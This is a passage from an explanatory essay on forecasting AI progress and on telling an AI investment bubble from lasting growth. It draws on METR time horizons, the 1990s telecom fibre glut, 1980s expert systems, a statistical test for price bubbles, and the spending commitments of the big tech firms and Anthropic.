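Cotra had more to go on than one noisy estimate. Opus 4.6 had completed, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Agents had also written a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Writing one would take a person weeks or months. She also had reason to expect faster growth, because very long projects can usually be split into smaller pieces. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on projects of almost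 any size.

Even so, her revised guess was probably too high. METR's November figure was about a quarter of it. The change of tasks may explain part of the gap, but extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at METR's latest doubling time would still give only about 68 hours by the end of the year. Her January median, slightly above the long-run trend, worked better because it gave some weight to the possibility of a change in slope without assuming one.

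AI forecasters do not consistently guess too low, so always guessing higher would not correct their errors. Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 were far too low. For 2025, the AI Digest respondents were about right on most benchmarks and much too low on revenue, while the forecasts in *AI 2027* were too high.

### Pauses and plateaus

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks observers still mostly underestimate AI progress. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), he compared them to people who dismissed Covid-19 in its first weeks because case numbers were still small. He said that observers talk to two successive models, notice little difference and conclude that progress has stalled, although measurements such as METR's show steady growth. He extended those trends to predict that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by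 mid-2026.

That forecast did well. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon passed eight hours in February. The lower end of its confidence interval was below eight hours, but METR's later figure of 27 hours leaves little doubt that the eight-hour mark has been passed. However, these horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, and few employers would say that a model that fails half the time can do a full day's work independently.

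Schrittwieser is right that short pauses reveal very little. If horizons double every seven months, two models released ten weeks apart should differ by only about 25%, while each estimate can easily be off by a factor of two. The ratio between two such estimates can be off by a factor of about 2.7, or 1.4 doublings. Two equal measurements would therefore count strongly against the trend only if they were about ten months apart, or five months apart if the doubling time were 3.6 months. The same uncertainty limits confidence in the trend, because a real plateau could look like a pause for just as long.

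Schrittwieser wrote that it would be very surprising if such a consistent trend suddenly stopped. The main objection is that a past trend alone isn't a reason to expect more growth. Epidemiologists in early 2020 had a better argument because they knew that each patient was infecting several others and that almost everyone was still susceptible. Those facts explained the growth and also implied that it would end as fewer people remained susceptible.

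This objection matters more the further ahead a forecast goes. Schrittwieser's covered about nine months, and there was good reason to expect growth to continue that long because companies had already ordered much of the hardware for the next models. Solar forecasters who ignored the trend also did worse for many years than those who simply extended it. A forecast for 2030 needs more support, because most of the data centres it would require have not yet been built or funded.

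## How can a hype cycle or bubble be told from lasting growth?

Fast growth neither proves nor rules out a bubble, because a bubble depends on how much investors pay compared with what they later earn. Better signs are how much of the equipment is in use, whether customers stay, and whether revenue covers the full cost of serving them. In late 2026, AI chips are scarce and customers are paying far more than a year ago. But some companies have promised to spend more than they can afford unless revenue keeps growing quickly for several years.

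### The Gartner hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, drew the hype cycle in 1995. Her curve climbs from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", then rises gently to a "plateau of productivity". Every year Gartner's analysts place new technologies along it. Gartner tells clients they can use the method to decide when to invest. It also tells them that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a forecast.

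The left half of the hype cycle curve traces enthusiasm, which rises and falls, and the right half traces performance, which improves along an S-curve. No single quantity follows the whole curve, so it is hard to say what measurement would prove it wrong. The analysts use their judgement to place each technology on the curve, after arguing with colleagues.

*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined 46 technologies from Gartner's 2003 to 2009 reports on energy and utilities. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it), the paper also counted news articles and online searches. It strongly criticised Gartner's method and suggested basing the method on a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate a technology's position on the cycle. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016)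 later reviewed the evidence for the model's claimed ability to forecast. Steinert co-wrote both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

Other checks of the hype cycle model have also been unfavourable. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) found that patterns of hype varied a lot among internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* concludes that two decades of Gartner's predictions held up "not that well". In August 2024, *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle of excitement, disappointment and widespread use, and that about six in ten of all the technologies that fell into the trough of disappointment never came out.

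*The Economist*'s count is more useful than Gartner's curve because the curve shows every technology recovering, while the count puts the chance of recovery from the trough at about 40%.

Gartner's hype cycle is hard to test, as its verdict on AI shows. Gartner (2024) declared in August that generative AI was past the peak of inflated expectations, because businesses were turning from excitement about the models to profitable uses. OpenAI's revenue has since grown more than tenfold, and corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. If investment measures expectations, they had not yet peaked. But Gartner could reply that it meant managers' expectations, or that revenue often grows during the trough that follows the peak. The hype cycle is a reasonable reminder that enthusiasm tends to overshoot, but it can't predict when that will happen or which technologies will recover.

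### Internet traffic in the 1990s

The telecom boom of the late 1990s is the closest parallel to today's spending on data centres. Companies raised huge sums to lay optical fibre because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. A 1998 US Commerce Department report said that traffic "doubles every 100 days", and more than a dozen companies built expensive networks, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*.

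In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimated the actual traffic on US internet backbones, the main long-distance links. The growth rates below follow from their figures for each December.

| Period | Traffic (terabytes a month) | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 1.0 to 16.3 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 1994–1996 | 16.3 to 1,500 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 1996–2000 | 1,500 to 20,000–35,000 | 1.9–2.2 | 11–13 |

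Internet traffic did grow at the famous rate, but only for two years. People kept quoting that rate long after traffic had returned to doubling once a year. They made the same mistake as people who treated OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling of training compute as permanent, except that companies borrowed money because they expected traffic to keep growing that fast.

Some of the confusion came from mixing up supply and demand. Executives at UUNet, which ran the world's largest internet backbone, often spoke of a doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010) explained on a network engineers' mailing list that for most of the period they meant the capacity of UUNet's own network, not internet traffic.

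Investors could have known at the time, because Coffman and Odlyzko had reported the slowdown in early 1998, using data to the end of 1997. Simple arithmetic would also have cast doubt on the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. That rate is 12.6-fold growth a year, which would have taken traffic from 1,500 terabytes a month in December 1996 to about 236,000 two years later. The real figure was between 5,000 and 8,000. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that if traffic had doubled every three months since the end of 1994, every American internet user would have been receiving 5 megabits a second around the clock by 2000. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that most people were still using modems that ran at 28 kilobits a second at best, typically for less than an hour a day.

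Yet people kept repeating the claim. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, wrote that data traffic in 1999 was doubling every 90 days. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic doubling every three or four months proved that fibre supply could not meet demand.

Most commercial networks kept their traffic figures secret, but academic networks published theirs, which showed spare capacity building up. When JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to North America in May 1998, it described brisk use of the new capacity in a press release. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. Weekday use of the link had fallen from almost 60% of capacity to about 35%.

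The Swiss academic network's link to the United States shows the same thing over a longer period. From May 1996 to February 2001, annual growth was 88% for traffic and 165% for capacity, so capacity per unit of traffic rose about fivefold. Odlyzko notes that this improved the service, since a half-empty link gives users the fast responses they like. The same excess capacity would be a financial problem for a company that had borrowed to build the link.

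### A real exponential and a bubble at once

Internet traffic grew exponentially, doubling every year through the peak of the boom, but many investments in the technology were still bad. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the crash of 2000 to investors realising that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. They also thought supply and demand might be roughly in balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling.

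The growth rate determined how long new capacity went unused. Suppose a company builds a network with ten times the capacity its customers currently need. Demand must double 3.3 times to fill it. That takes 11 months if demand doubles every 100 days, but three years and four months if it doubles once a year. During the extra time, the company pays interest on its debt and rivals can install newer equipment that carries more data for less money, so the company can fail even if every fibre it laid eventually carries traffic.

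Data volume was also a poor guide to revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that US internet backbones carried at least 13 times as much data as the country's mobile phones at the end of 2000. But mobile phone companies took in about $49 billion a year, while all internet connections brought in less than $25 billion. It would likewise be a mistake to infer AI revenue from the number of tokens that models process or the computing power of the chips sold.

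### Expert systems in the 1980s

The AI boom of the 1980s went wrong in another way. It centred on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, for example to diagnose faults in machines. Large companies set up AI groups, start-ups sold software for writing the rules, and the American and Japanese governments funded big research programmes.

Researchers worried about the boom while it was still growing. At a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case in which every start-up failed and funding for AI vanished within five years. He called this an "AI Winter" but did not think it likely. His Yale colleague Roger Schank was more pessimistic. He said big companies were filling their AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. When those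 groups produced less than their managers had hoped, he expected the managers to turn against AI and tell the government so. An official from DARPA, the US military's research agency, thought the people running the government programmes were level-headed and the funding would probably continue.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that a market once predicted to reach $4 billion turned out to be about a tenth of that. He checked how systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications had fared by 1992. About a third were still thriving, while most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

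Gill found that many of the abandoned systems had met their technical and economic goals. Companies dropped them mainly because users didn't accept them, the developers left, nobody had planned for maintenance, or priorities changed, so a better benchmark would not have predicted their abandonment. *Expert Systems Strategies*, a trade newsletter at the time, even described buyers as increasingly confident because they had found that the technology worked.

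Keeping a third of the systems after five years means losing about 20% a year. Rising sales can hide losses of that size until sales slow down. If a vendor installs 50% more systems each year while a fifth of the existing ones fall out of use, the number in use still rises every year. An investor in the 1980s would have learned more by asking last year's customers whether they still used the product than by counting new ones.

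### Testing prices for explosive growth

Economists have also looked for bubbles in share prices alone. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the best-known method in 2015.

An investor who knowingly pays more than a company's future earnings justify must expect to sell at an even higher price. If investors want a return of 8% a year, the unjustified part of the price, the bubble, has to grow 8% a year on average. If they also see a 20% chance each year that the bubble collapses to nothing, it has to grow 35% in the years when it survives (1.08 / 0.8 = 1.35). The bubble therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth.

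To look for this, one takes the price relative to earnings or dividends, y, and fits

y(this month) − y(last month) = α + β·y(last month) + error

In practice the equation also includes a few earlier changes in y. If β is negative, a high ratio tends to fall back towards its average. If β is zero, the ratio wanders at random. If β is positive, the ratio rises faster the higher it gets, which is called explosive growth. Dividing by earnings matters because the ratio doesn't change if price and earnings both rise tenfold.

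A bubble that has burst is hard to see in a long record because the rise and fall partly cancel out. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore fit the equation over many periods that end in the same month but start at different times, and keep the strongest result. They compare it with results from simulated random wandering, then repeat the process for the next month.

The test flagged the booms before the crashes of 1929 and 1987 when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends for the S&P 500. It also flagged the dot-com boom from late 1995, more than four years before the peak, and the index rose about 2.5-fold in between. Even at its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, the S&P 500 was more than a quarter higher than in November 1995, so an investor who sold at the first signal and stayed out would have lost out despite being right about the bubble.

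The test also gives false alarms. It flagged late 2008 and early 2009, when the ratio was collapsing, because a steep fall can look explosive too. False alarms also happen by chance. With a 5% false-alarm rate, testing seven companies whose shares moved independently would falsely flag at least one 30% of the time.

The most serious problem is that justified optimism can produce the same pattern. In a simple textbook model, a company that pays out all its earnings is worth 1/(r − g) times next year's earnings, where r is the return investors want and g is the long-run growth rate they expect. The table shows what happens if r stays at 8% and g rises by one percentage point each year.

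| Year | Expected long-run growth | Price relative to earnings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 20 | |
| 2 | 4% | 25 | +5 |
| 3 | 5% | 33 | +8 |
| 4 | 6% | 50 | +17 |
| 5 | 7% | 100 | +50 |

The ratio is explosive even though nobody in the example is buying just to resell. Whether the price is reasonable depends on whether 7% growth is realistic, and no amount of price data can show whether it is.

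The test can also miss a bubble. Nvidia's earnings come largely from other companies' spending on data centres. If that spending turned out to be a mistake, Nvidia's earnings would fall along with its share price, and the ratio between them might have looked normal while both were rising. This matters because people now worry about investment at least as much as share prices.

The test is also hard to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the centre of the boom, because neither has a useful record of market prices. Anthropic sold shares to the public only in November 2026, and OpenAI is still private. The test can be run on Nvidia or the technology giants, but their value depends on a lot besides AI. In October, for example, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, its worst one-day fall ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum reports that investors were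 worried about slowing growth in its search business.

### Is the demand for AI real?

Prices are better evidence of demand than sellers' statements. When Microsoft reported its results in October, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, but Crowe said much the same about fibre in 2000. If data centres were full of idle chips, their owners would cut prices to attract customers. Instead, the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. In this respect, AI looks quite unlike the academic networks of the late 1990s, where usage of each link was falling.

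However, a shortage today is only weak evidence that the data centres opening in 2028 will be needed. The glut in fibre came partly from networks that were still under construction when investors lost confidence. AI companies are ordering chips and buildings for demand two or more years away, and if many data centres open at the same time, a shortage could become a surplus within months.

AI companies also have paying customers. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48% in a year. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, according to EconoTimes. More than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million, and about 250 spent at least $10 million. Companies don't usually spend $10 million a year on an experiment. As chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Jerome Powell said in October 2025 that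 today's highly valued companies, unlike those of the dot-com era, have earnings.

Counting customers failed to tell hype from lasting growth in the case of expert systems. The filing's totals don't show how many customers from a year ago still pay, or whether they now spend more. Because revenue is growing several-fold a year, even heavy customer losses would be hard for outsiders to see. Renewal rates would distinguish lasting use from trials much better than the number of businesses that have adopted AI.

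Some AI revenue may also replace other revenue. If people ask a chatbot instead of searching, the chatbot's revenue counts as growth, but the industry's total revenue grows by less than its AI revenue. Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and Chittum cites investors' fears that AI is taking business away from search.

### Can the spenders afford it?

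Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital expenditure. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had free cash flow of $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came in the last quarter, when the twelve-month total dropped by $88 billion, and another drop of that size would make it negative.

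Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion because the company spent more, not because its business weakened. Its purchases of property and equipment rose by $95 billion while free cash flow fell by only $57 billion, so the cash coming in from its operations must have risen by about $38 billion.

Free cash flow can fall in both a bubble and a sound expansion, since a company building factories for a product that will sell well also spends cash before it earns any. It does show how much more companies can spend without outside money. The four companies could once pay for their data centres out of their own income, so an investment mistake would have cost mainly their shareholders. As the cash runs out, lenders and outside partners take on more of the risk. Meta, for instance, is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana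 and Texas. Others are providing the rest, and Meta will pay to lease the sites from 2028 and 2029.

During a boom, spending on equipment reduces profit more slowly than free cash flow, because companies spread the cost over the equipment's expected life. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. Buying this equipment reduces free cash flow by the full cost at once but each quarter's profit by only a twenty-fourth of that cost.

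The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that technology companies assume too long a life for their chips and so overstate their profits. A server bought for $60,000 and written off evenly over six years is still worth $30,000 in the accounts after three. If it loses 28% of its value a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed in their study of training costs, it is worth about $22,000. Burry's argument is plausible when new chips are plentiful, but it is weaker now because rental prices are rising and owners are earning more from old chips than they expected.

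For a rough estimate of how much the spending needs to bring in, suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 in the same proportions as Alphabet, their buildings last 20 years, and they want a 10% return. They then need about $165 billion a year: $79 billion to replace the servers, $13 billion for the buildings and $73 billion for the return. This has to come from income left after paying for electricity and staff, and 2027's spending will add a similar or larger amount. By comparison, the whole generative AI market's revenue is approaching $200 billion a year, before any costs. This comparison overstates the gap, because some of the spending isn't for AI, and AI also makes money indirectly by improving products such as advertising. But present AI revenue would not be enough to justify several years of spending at this level.

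### Promises to buy

Companies have also signed contracts that extend years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. That is about two years of its revenue. Anthropic's commitments and leases, almost all for computing, come to $900.9 billion, about 11 times its yearly revenue at the October rate. Some of its contracts require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity.

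Anthropic's total is less alarming than it looks because the payments are spread over many years. About $71 billion is due in the first twelve months, and a cumulative $452 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. If the payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 are spread evenly, they come to $117 billion a year. The table compares this with what Anthropic's revenue would be in the middle of that period, starting from $81 billion a year in October 2026.

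| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue in mid-2029 ($bn a year) | Commitments as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 145% |
| 20% | 129 | 91% |
| 50% | 227 | 52% |
| 100% | 471 | 25% |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing, almost 60% of its $17 billion in revenue. Under its existing contracts, that share would stay the same until 2029 if revenue grew about 42% a year. Anthropic's recorded growth has always been far faster, so it could slow a great deal and the company could still pay for its computing. If revenue grew only 20% a year, however, the existing contracts would take nearly all of it, and Anthropic will probably sign more.

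The commitments are therefore a good measure of how much growth the industry is counting on, but they don't show whether that growth will happen. They also make companies financially dependent on one another. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers would be left with data centres they had built for it, and some of those suppliers have made long-term commitments of their own.

Suppliers sometimes fund their own customers. During the telecom boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to network companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. Sales looked strong until the borrowers failed. AI has similar arrangements. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer and the customer spends it all on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion in sales without any money coming from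 outside.

Comparing what an AI company pays for computing with what its customers pay it helps show how much its spending depends on investors. On that measure, Anthropic no longer needs investors' money to pay for its computing, because its revenue more than covered that bill in the third quarter. However, some of its customers are start-ups that themselves rely on investors' money. The same comparison for OpenAI would need figures that the company doesn't publish.

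### The cases for and against a bubble

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has defended the spending most directly. He told analysts in October that spreading the investment over 25 years would be more convenient, but that the opportunity is here now and Amazon can fund it. The company expects its cloud division to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Jassy has an interest in saying so, but the forecast is specific enough to check. If capital expenditure rises 37% next year, as Fitzgerald's forecast of a trillion dollars for the four companies implies, cloud growth of 40% would barely outpace the growth in spending.

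Meta's case depends on falling costs. The company says that its AI system Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse should then become profitable once its revenue has grown. Costs per task have fallen quickly before, so this is possible. But if rivals cut their costs as much, competition may force Meta to pass most of the saving on to customers, which would be good for the economy but wouldn't repay investors.

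When technology shares fell in August 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) set out the opposing view in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*. He argued that the trouble with the AI bubble was that the hype would probably go on for a while, not that the bubble was bursting. The hype did go on, and customers have since spent far more on AI than sceptics expected. But his argument was about productivity, and high revenue doesn't show whether AI has raised it. A company may buy AI because its competitors do, or use it for work that adds little.

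Productivity figures should eventually show whether AI's growth is lasting, because customers can't keep paying for something that doesn't make them more productive or better off. But this will take years. Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.5% over a decade, or 0.05% a year, while Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates 9%, or almost 0.9% a year. If US productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for other reasons, it would take around six years of data to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and by then the chips in data centres built this year will be at the end of their accounting life.

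Rental prices, renewal rates and the gap between revenue and full costs respond much sooner. In a telecom-style glut, rental prices would fall while usage kept growing, and lenders would suffer more than users. In a repeat of the expert-systems bust, existing customers would cancel or cut back even though the models still passed their tests. Share prices and free cash flow could fall in both cases, and also in a healthy expansion.
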